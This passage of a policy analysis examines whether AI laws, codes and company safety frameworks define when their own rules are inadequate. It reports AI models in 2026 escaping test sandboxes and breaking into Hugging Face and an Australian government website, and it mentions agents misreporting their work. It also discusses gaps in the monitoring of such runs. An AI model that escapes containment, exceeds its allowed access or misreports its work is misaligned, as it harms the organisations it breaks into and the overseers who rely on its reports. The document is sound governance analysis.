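The wording of the law made things worse. In 2019 the inquiry concluded that the tower's walls did not comply with the regulations because they had not adequately resisted the fire. By that reasoning, any wall that fails in a fire has breached the requirement, so, as with "adequately contained", no fire could show that the requirement was too weak. After the disaster, the government also argued that its guidance had already ruled out such panels because it restricted "filler material", which the government said included the plastic core. Many in the industry had read the guidance differently, which made it inadequate in practice whichever reading was right.

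In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres high. It removed the old national ratings, including Class 0, from the guidance in March 2025, nearly 24 years after the test that contradicted Class 0.

### What made the criteria work

| Case | What the standard promised | Failure criterion named in advance | Contrary evidence | Time to respond | What changed |
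|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ETOPS** | A twin will almost never lose both engines | Yes, shutdown rates for the world fleet and for each airline | In 2018, a report that one engine's failure would make the other's likelier | 30 days for an airline's review; 5 days from signature to effect in 2018 | Better engines and longer permitted distances; shorter ones for some 787s |
| **SHA-1** | A collision costs about 2⁸⁰ hashes | Yes, the cost itself, but with no stated response | Attacks in 2005, 2017 and 2020 | About a year to the first warning, 25 years to full retirement | Agencies move to stronger functions |
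| **Davis-Besse** | Workers will find leaks before serious corrosion | Only for other things | A cavity in the reactor head in 2002 | Under 7 months to the task force's report | Managers endorsed 49 recommendations |
| ***Salmonella*** | Cleaner poultry will mean less illness | For plants, but not for the standard | Contamination fell and illness did not | Years to a proposal, withdrawn after 8 months | No new limits when FSIS withdrew the proposal |
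| **Cladding** | Class 0 surfaces will keep fire from spreading up a wall | No | Fires from 1991 onwards and a test in 2001 | 17 years from the test to the ban | Combustible cladding banned on new tall residential buildings |

Criteria worked best where the relevant events were frequent, people agreed on how to measure them, and somebody had to act on the result. ETOPS meets all three conditions, although the duty to act falls more on airlines and manufacturers than on the FAA. Frequency did not matter for SHA-1, because its security claim was about how much computation an attack would take, and one good method was enough to disprove it. The measurement was beyond dispute, but nobody had to act by a fixed date, and retiring SHA-1 took a long time. FSIS had thousands of samples and an agreed test, but its power to act on the results was in doubt.

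These conditions are not sufficient. The NRC had frequent data, agreed definitions and ample authority, and still missed the cavity. Someone also has to show that the figure is connected to the harm, as EASA's formula does for engines, and keep watching for causes the formula leaves out. Among the five cases, contrary evidence led to restrictions fastest when a manufacturer reported that an assumption had failed and the regulator could restrict flights without first proving that the fleet had exceeded its limit.

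Lesser AI failures, such as agents misreporting their work, are frequent, but catastrophes are not. Nobody has an equivalent of EASA's formula that would convert a count of lesser failures into a risk of catastrophe. Staged break-ins could supply parts of such a formula, but the estimates would become more outdated with every new model, whereas a jet engine stays much the same for years.

AI safety has few agreed ways to measure failure. Companies run different tests, their monitors catch different things, and a model that recognises a test can make the result unreliable. Because the developer holds the records, outsiders cannot check a claim that a model escaped the way they can check a SHA-1 collision. Most places also have no body that is obliged to act on a failure. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can report some of what they find, but they cannot stop a training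 run.

Measurement looks like the easiest of the missing conditions to supply, and developers can start on it without a new law. Airlines and the FAA argued over whether a pilot's brief turn of a start control counts as a shutdown, and they could compare fleets once they had settled such questions. AI developers would have to settle similar questions, such as whether an agent that reaches an outside chatbot through an approved server has escaped.

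## What AI laws and official codes say about their own inadequacy

Legislators could settle such measurement questions for AI developers, and could also specify what should happen if their own rules prove too weak. To check whether they have, one can look in each law or code for a failure criterion (a result that would show the rules to be inadequate), a duty to look for that result, a person or body that decides whether it has occurred, and a consequence for the rules. Most AI laws and codes have some of these, but usually to catch companies that break the rules.

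### Systems that comply with the EU's AI Act and still present a risk

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first. Suppliers' duties include managing risks, keeping logs and letting people oversee the system. Each EU country has a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. Article 82 explicitly allows for the possibility that compliance is not enough, by setting out what the authority must do when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

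Suppose triage software meets every requirement but often ranks older women with heart attacks as less urgent than they are. The case would proceed as follows under the text on the European Commission's *Article 82* page.

1. The authority evaluates the software and consults the national body that protects fundamental rights.
2. If the software complies but endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the company to remove the risk without undue delay. It may set a deadline.
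3. The company corrects all the affected systems that it has supplied in the EU.
4. The country immediately informs the Commission, which is the EU's executive, and the other member countries. It describes the software, its supply chain, the risk and the measures taken.
5. The Commission consults the countries and companies concerned, decides whether the measures were justified and, where necessary, proposes others.

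Every step of the procedure deals with the software. A conforming system that presents an unacceptable risk is strong evidence that the requirements are insufficient, but nobody has to reconsider them. If nine other companies sell software with the same fault, the authorities must repeat the procedure for each one. In the last step, the Commission could propose changing the requirements, but it doesn't have to.

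The failure criterion is also vague. Under EU product law, a product presents a risk when its potential harm goes beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its purpose, so the authority has to judge how many heart attacks a system can miss before it counts as a risk.

An authority can often avoid Article 82 altogether. Article 9 of the Act requires the company to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". If the authority finds the risk unacceptable, it can argue that the company judged wrongly and therefore did not comply. The word "adequately" in the containment standard allowed the same argument. The authority has a reason to argue this, because the Act provides fines for breaking its requirements but not for presenting a risk while meeting them. Findings under Article 82 may therefore be rare even if the requirements are weak.

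Oddly, the Act's procedure for tracing a faulty system to a faulty standard starts with a finding that the system is non-compliant. Under Article 79, an authority that restricts a non-compliant system must report whether shortcomings in a technical standard caused the non-compliance. If another country or the Commission disputes the restriction, and the Commission then upholds it and agrees that the standard was the cause, Article 81 requires the Commission to start the procedure for challenging the standard. That duty does not arise if nobody disputes the restriction, or if the authority found under Article 82 that the system complied.

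The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, leaves Article 82 unchanged but postpones the requirements for high-risk systems (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and toys. Until then, an authority can hardly find that a high-risk system complies, so Article 82, which covers only systems found to comply, has almost nothing to apply to. The Act also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, so Article 82 would not cover an agent that escapes during training.

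### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Many of the Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Companies need something more specific to build to, so the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for technical standards in ten areas, including risk management and cybersecurity. Standards written at the Commission's request are called harmonised standards. According to the European Ombudsman, the EU has regulated products this way since 1985, with essential requirements in the law and technical details in the standards.

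When the European Commission is satisfied with a harmonised standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. Under the wording reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirements.

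Although the presumption is strictly about conformity, not safety, an authority that doubts the triage software would have to argue that its accuracy is not "appropriate" even though it passed the detailed test the Commission had accepted. The standards can also affect who checks a system. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product. Under the amended AI Act, the manufacturer can still do so if the product contains a high-risk AI system, provided it also follows harmonised standards or official substitutes that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. A manufacturer that follows a weak standard could therefore avoid review by an outside assessor who might have noticed the weakness.

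In May 2026 the Commission still expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first AI standards that year, and it must review each standard before citing it. The recitals (stated reasons) of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) give the delay in preparing standards as one reason why complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected. Legislators have already revised the Act's timetable because companies lacked the means to comply, and nobody yet has evidence on whether complying will be enough.

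### Challenging or replacing a standard

Once the Commission has cited a standard, a member country or the European Parliament can formally object to it under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards. The objector must explain in detail why the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements it is meant to cover. After consulting experts, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, and it can ask the standards body to revise the standard.

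This procedure can apply to part of a standard. In January 2015 the Commission cited a standard for earth-moving machinery but excluded its clause on how well the operator can see from the driving position. Manufacturers could still rely on the rest, much as NIST let people keep using SHA-1 for some purposes.

But the objector has to compare the standard with the law. An objection can succeed if the triage standard allows more errors than the law does, but it won't help if the law itself allows too many or if nobody can tell how many it allows. The regulation also doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for evidence against a standard. A hospital that finds a dangerous gap would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object, and the Commission has no fixed deadline for its decision.

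The Commission can also write its own technical rules, called common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Article 41* page lists two conditions that must both hold before it does so. The first is that the standards bodies have refused the Commission's request, missed its deadline, departed from what it asked for, or produced standards that "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". The second is that the Commission has not cited a harmonised standard covering the requirements and does not expect to do so within a reasonable period.

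Common specifications remedy missing standards more than failed ones. If a cited triage standard proved dangerous, the Commission would first have to withdraw the citation, and because the test in Article 41 is whether a citation "has been published", lawyers could dispute whether withdrawal was enough. Weakness on physical safety is not in itself a ground for adopting common specifications, although it might count as a departure from the Commission's request. Once common specifications exist, a country that thinks they fall short of the law must tell the Commission, which amends them "if appropriate".

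The Omnibus requires the Commission to ask for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws at the same time. This should save manufacturers a good deal of duplicated testing. But if one standard confers the presumption of conformity under several laws, a mistake in it will weaken all of them.

### Reviews of the AI Act

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to change the lists of banned AI practices and high-risk uses, according to Springlex's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas. These reviews could reveal that a dangerous use had escaped the rules, but they do not cover whether the requirements are strong enough for the high-risk uses already listed.

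That question belongs in the Commission's report on the whole Act, which is due by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. By the first deadline, the requirements will have applied to triage software for 20 months and to AI in lifts for 12 months. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", but the Act does not specify what results would make them necessary.

Legislators have already extended the list of banned practices because of harm. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Its recitals cite the widespread use of such systems as a reason. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms are real but complains that legislators rushed the bans and bypassed the Article 112 review.

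Waiting for a yearly review would hardly have served the victims of these images better, but the complaint identifies a real weakness. Without a criterion written in advance, legislators respond most readily to visible harms that cause public outrage. A standard that let triage software misjudge one patient in 200 might cause more deaths without ever being reported in the news.

The new ban also covers systems that were not designed to make such images but foreseeably can, if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This suits a ban, because a company whose system makes many such images cannot excuse them by listing its safeguards. But the wording has the same weakness as "adequately contained", so legislators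 will learn little about which safeguards work.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to do this. Signatories such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promise to write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date.

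Measure 1.3 of the code covers updates. A developer must assess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the framework, has been or will be materially undermined. The code gives examples of such grounds:

- The developer is about to change how it develops models in a way that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable.
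- Serious incidents or near misses, involving its own models or similar ones, are likely to indicate that the risks are not acceptable.
- The risks have changed or are likely to change, for example because a safeguard has become less effective or a model has gained new capabilities.

The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. To assess adequacy, the developer asks whether the framework suits the risks of its models, given how it develops and sells them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it lists each time it did not follow the framework, explains why, and plans how to prevent further lapses.

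No other AI text discussed here distinguishes as clearly between whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. A developer cannot complete the assessment just by showing that its staff followed the rules, and it cannot answer every failure by promising to follow them better. The reference to similar models is also valuable because, when one company's agents break into another organisation's systems, every signatory with comparable agents has to consider whether its own framework would have prevented the break-in.

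Under Measure 1.3 of the code, the developer makes nearly all the decisions. Suppose the gateway of a developer's training environment blocks an agent that was trying to reach a hospital's login page. The developer decides whether this was a near miss and whether it is likely to indicate an unacceptable risk. The developer has also chosen and justified the criteria for acceptable risk, under another part of the code. It then carries out the assessment and decides how to change the framework. One developer might reassess after every blocked attempt and another only once a year, and both could claim to have followed the measure.

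Regulators get some information they can use to question these decisions. Signatories promise to give the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, each new version of their framework within five business days, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning of the model's involvement. A blocked attempt is not a breach, so the AI Office would mostly not hear about near misses. The code allows, but does not require, a developer to write into its framework a number, such as three unauthorised external actions in a year, at which it must reassess.

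The code itself is also subject to review. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission must assess whether the code covers the Act's obligations, regularly evaluate whether it achieves its objectives, and publish an assessment of its adequacy. If the code is inadequate, the Commission may impose common rules in its place. The article therefore establishes who must review the code and what may follow, but not what result would count as failure. The Commission and the board of EU member countries declared the code adequate on 1 August 2025, about three weeks after its publication. They could judge what the code covered, but it had been used too little for them to judge whether it worked.

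If its evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also request safeguards or restrict the model's sale, even if it has not found that the developer broke a rule. Like Article 82, this protects the public from one model without changing the code. The EU's technology chief may have had such powers in mind when she called the Act sufficient for rogue AI systems, but the Act names no event that would show she was wrong.

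### California's SB 813

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law sets up a scheme for designating independent verification organisations, private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is voluntary, so no developer has to hire such an organisation.

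A state agency has until January 2028 to decide how it will choose these organisations and how it will suspend or remove them. In the final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the suspension procedures must consider six matters:

1. failures to adhere to appropriate standards
2. material misrepresentations in the organisation's application, audit reports or disclosures
3. conflicts of interest that impair its independence
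4. failure to keep adequate documentation
5. conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
6. lapses in cybersecurity

The list does not include harm caused by a system that the organisation assessed. If an organisation followed every standard, kept perfect records and approved five systems that each went on to injure people, the agency could suspend it only by treating the injuries as a sign of incompetence, or by adding harm to the agency's procedures as a ground for suspension, which the law allows but does not require.

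An earlier draft, from March 2025, did include harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) analyses that draft, under which the state's Attorney General could revoke a certifier's designation if an AI model or application it had certified "causes a significant harm", or if new technology had made the certifier's methods for keeping risk acceptable obsolete. Both grounds concern adequacy, since a certifier could lose its designation on either one even if it followed its approved plan exactly.

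These grounds were far from complete. The California Chamber of Commerce asked what "significant harm" meant. Consumer and children's groups worried that a certifier might keep its designation while the models it certified repeatedly caused harm that never counted as significant. The committee's staff noted that the bill did not explain how the Attorney General would monitor such matters, apart from reading the certifier's own audit and annual report. The draft therefore set a vague criterion, specified who would decide whether it was met and provided for a possible consequence, but it required little monitoring.

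Under that draft, a defendant sued over injury or property damage could escape liability by showing that the AI system was certified at the time, unless the misconduct was intentional. After objections, the bill's author agreed to replace this with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could try to rebut. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that by January 2026 the bill had dropped that presumption and proposed a state commission instead. Legislators may have seen less need for a way to withdraw legal protection once the bill offered less of it.

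There is also a good argument against removing an organisation automatically after harm. Suppose it assesses 50 systems a year, and even a well-assessed system has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm in that year. The probability of at least one such case is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A competent organisation would lose its designation in about two years out of five. If the agency instead opened a review at the third case, a competent organisation would face one by chance in about 1.4 percent of years, while an organisation whose systems have a 5 percent chance of causing harm would face one in about 46 percent. The state could have kept harm in the law as a reason for review rather than for automatic removal.

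The bill also lost some of its means of testing standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes the draft of June 2026. That draft had no ground for suspension based on harm, but it required a yearly review of standards and allowed pilot programmes to evaluate the standards' effectiveness. The final law omits the pilot programmes and has the agency review its requirements and criteria "regularly". The review must take account of changes in law, technology and best practice, but evidence of harm is again not on the list.

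The final law treats audits in lawsuits much better than the first draft, of March 2025, did. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A court can therefore examine how a system that passed its audit caused an injury and conclude that passing was not enough. Under the draft, many such cases would have ended as soon as the defendant produced a certificate. The law does not require the agency to study the verdicts, though it would be foolish to ignore them.

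### Other American laws

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would also have required a yearly outside audit of whether each developer complied with its own framework. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

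Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and from 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary. These reports could become useful evidence about whether frameworks work, but the law's definition of an incident leaves out most precursors. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, but one that hurts nobody would normally count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also provides for a yearly review of which developers and models it should cover, but it does not specify what pattern of incidents would show that its requirements were too weak.

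New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will collect the reports. The shorter deadline gets information to the state sooner but leaves open what the state should conclude from it.

SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026, includes a yearly outside audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. All three tasks concern conformity, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant in the week after its agents broke into a hospital, provided that it had followed its framework.

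In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which licensed verification organisations would examine large developers twice a year. They would check compliance and also assess whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. SB 315 does not include this adequacy assessment. The draft would still need to define adequacy, because otherwise two verifiers could look at the same near misses and reach opposite conclusions.

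### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. Its requirements include setting objectives, assessing risks, auditing the organisation's own work and correcting failures. Senior managers must also review at planned intervals whether the management system is still suitable, adequate and effective.

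ISO/IEC 42001 requires managers to review whether their AI management system is adequate, but they judge adequacy against objectives they chose themselves. ISO normally reviews each of its standards every five years, when national standards bodies vote on whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. These bodies can consider accidents at certified companies, but no number of accidents obliges them to vote for a revision. The European Commission has declined to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality-management requirement because the standard's goals and definitions differ from the Act's, and has asked for a new standard.

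The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, promises even less. It is voluntary and deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. It promises no particular level of risk, so harm at an organisation that follows it cannot contradict it. NIST did write that it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy, and it planned a formal review by 2028. If NIST states beforehand how much improvement it expects, the result of that review could count for or against the framework.

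| Text | Failure criterion for the rules | Duty to look | Who decides | What can happen to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 82** | A compliant system presents an unacceptable risk | Authorities evaluate suspect systems | National authority, then the Commission | Nothing automatic; the company must fix the system |
| **Harmonised standards** | The standard falls short of the law | None specific to this | The Commission, after an objection | It can restrict or withdraw the citation |
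| **AI Act, Article 112** | None | Yearly for the two lists; every four years for the whole Act | The Commission proposes, legislators decide | Amendment |
| **EU code, Measure 1.3** | Risks that the developer finds unacceptable | Every 12 months, or sooner with reasonable grounds | The developer | The developer updates its framework |
| **EU code as a whole** | Failure to cover the Act's obligations or achieve the code's objectives | Regular evaluation | The Commission | It may impose common rules |
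| **SB 813** | None | Regular review of requirements and criteria | State agency | Revision "as appropriate" |
| **SB 53 and the RAISE Act** | None | State offices collect incident reports | Legislators | Amendment |
| **Illinois SB 315** | None | Yearly audit, of compliance only | Legislators | Amendment |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | None | Managers review their own system; ISO reviews the standard about every five years | Managers; national standards bodies | Managers change their system; the bodies can revise or withdraw the standard |
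| **NIST framework** | None | Planned review by 2028 | NIST | Revision |

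## Company safety frameworks and the containment failures of 2026

Most of these laws and codes leave AI developers to write the detailed rules themselves, in frontier safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own standard, follows it and decides whether following it was enough. In 2026 all three disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, which gives outsiders some evidence about how good the rules are.

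### Conditions about models and conditions about the framework

Most conditions in company safety frameworks are about models. If a model gains some dangerous ability, the developer must add safeguards or stop. A condition about the framework itself would state what happens if those safeguards prove too weak. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment by many companies to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the right safeguards are ready. This is a condition about models. Companies also say they will update their policies periodically. That commitment concerns the framework, but periodic updates are due whether or not there is evidence that the framework is insufficient.

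The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains both kinds of condition. It tracks whether models can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each ability. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

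| Event | OpenAI's response under the framework | What the condition is about |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches High | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development | The model |
| A model reaches Critical | Safeguards during development too; development halts until OpenAI has specified what protection a Critical model needs | The model |
| OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected" | It checks the information and reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient | The framework |
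| Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, under three conditions | The framework |
| A model is approaching Critical | OpenAI expects to update the framework first | The framework |

The condition about safeguards not working is the closest the document comes to a falsification condition, but it is weak. OpenAI decides what counts as reasonable evidence, has no deadline for the review and does not have to publish the result. The framework is more specific about lowering OpenAI's requirements than about raising them. To lower them, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what another developer has done, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than that developer.

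Another part of the same document could supply a better condition. OpenAI says that for each safeguard it selects, it will identify a measure of how well the safeguard works and a threshold it should reach. If OpenAI published those thresholds, a measurement below one would contradict a named claim, as in the UL 4600 standard for self-driving cars. But the thresholds go in internal reports to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, and OpenAI may redact or summarise what it releases.

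The framework's main promise is harder to contradict. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It gives no probability, so even after such a disaster, OpenAI could say that it had kept the risk small and been unlucky.

### How twelve frameworks scored

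In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, looked for the same kind of gap at twelve companies. They took their benchmark from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, divided into four groups of equal weight. Scores ranged from 0 percent if the framework did not mention a practice to 100 percent if it described the practice in exemplary detail. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

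| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| **OpenAI** | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| **Google DeepMind** | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| **Median of the twelve** | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| **Best practice found at any company, combined** | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

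The low scores are partly due to the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. Their more useful finding for falsification is that all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Companies wrote "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Almost none committed to looking for unlisted kinds of risk, and seven had nothing on internal audit. In Google DeepMind's framework, the researchers singled out discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

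The scores cover what a company has written, not what it does. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Whatever xAI's reasons were, a company cannot be found in breach of a threshold that it can delete just as a model crosses it. SaferAI had also helped the company G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores can go out of date quickly too. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026.

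Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had four of the five highest framework scores, and all four disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026. A framework's score is therefore poor evidence of whether its rules are sufficient. The break-ins don't show that good frameworks are useless, because the companies with the most capable models also run the most dangerous tests, and careful companies may be more likely to find and disclose what went wrong.

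### Pausing while competitors continue

Under SaferAI's benchmark, a developer should commit to pausing if it cannot achieve the protection it said it needed. Most companies kept discretion over whether to pause, and often did not say who would make the final decision.

Companies have an understandable reason for this. If one developer stops, the others may continue with weaker safeguards, and the careful developer will have fallen behind without making anyone safer. OpenAI made roughly this complaint late in 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said that pausing its training had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

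The weakness in that argument is that a developer can keep a promise to be more careful than the least careful company even when every company's safeguards are too weak. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if several companies measure their risk against one another. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether that condition is met. A pause commitment that depends on competitors should therefore include a fixed minimum, such as a level of containment below which the company will not train, whatever anyone else does.

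Common rules would remove much of the difficulty. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared standards under which a company would have to prove its safeguards adequate whenever its models were about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare across labs and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer, which the Preparedness Framework does only in part.

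### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment, or sandbox, and broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected an intrusion about a week before the announcement. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the AI had reduced guardrails because the sandbox was supposed to contain it. CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that two models were involved, one of them unreleased.

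OpenAI had two published sets of rules at the time, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026. The second explains how the company's practices meet Californian and European law. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the Preparedness Framework is the one to test. As a signatory of the EU's code of practice, the company also had to reassess its framework after an incident like this one.

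The first question in telling an inadequate standard from one that was not followed is whether the standard's promise covers the harm. OpenAI's promise does not cover the break-in, which killed nobody and did not cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so it is not severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Strictly speaking, OpenAI's agents could break into a company every month without contradicting the framework's promise. The attack is a precursor, and it counts against the framework only because it showed that some of what OpenAI relied on to prevent severe harm did not work.

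Outsiders can only partly determine whether OpenAI followed its rules. The framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber ability. Its main text does not require these safeguards for testing the model. It does require security controls during development, but OpenAI did not say in its August statement about the incident whether the test environment had met them.

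According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that Pachocki said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

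One of the framework's rules may have made such tests more dangerous. To find out the most that a model can do, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests. This is sensible, since a criminal might find a way around the refusals. But it removes one safeguard, so the remaining ones have to be stronger than usual. OpenAI learned that a sandbox without monitoring was not strong enough after the failure harmed Hugging Face.

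### Which verdict the evidence supports

The evidence suggests the problem was inadequate rules more than poor execution. After the attack, OpenAI extended monitoring to runs that its old approach had left out and required stronger isolation for any run that executes model-written code. It did not announce that staff had broken a monitoring requirement. OpenAI would hardly have needed to change its requirements if following the existing ones would have prevented the attack.

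The assumption that the model was too weak to escape also failed. OpenAI had warned in its Preparedness Framework, 15 months before the attack, that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and limit all other risks. But it had not specified an observation that would tell staff when a particular model had become dangerous in this way. The nuclear industry made a similar mistake before Davis-Besse, when it relied on workers to find leaks early and did not say how anyone would find out if they failed to.

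Poor execution may also have been a cause. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, and Bonta counts 80 known incidents, as CBS News reports. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

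In an earlier incident on 18 June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face became public, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. According to the Associated Press, the Australian government said the agent had reached no personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the incident. If OpenAI knew about it in June, it had evidence that its containment did not work and should have reviewed its safeguards under its own framework. If it did not know, its monitoring missed an agent entering a government's computers. The first case would suggest that OpenAI carried out its rules poorly, and the second that the rules were inadequate.

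The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which applied the rules, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Staff had made the decision about monitoring before July, so a reorganisation that month could not explain it. The dispute therefore matters more for whether OpenAI will carry out its new rules than for what caused the attack.

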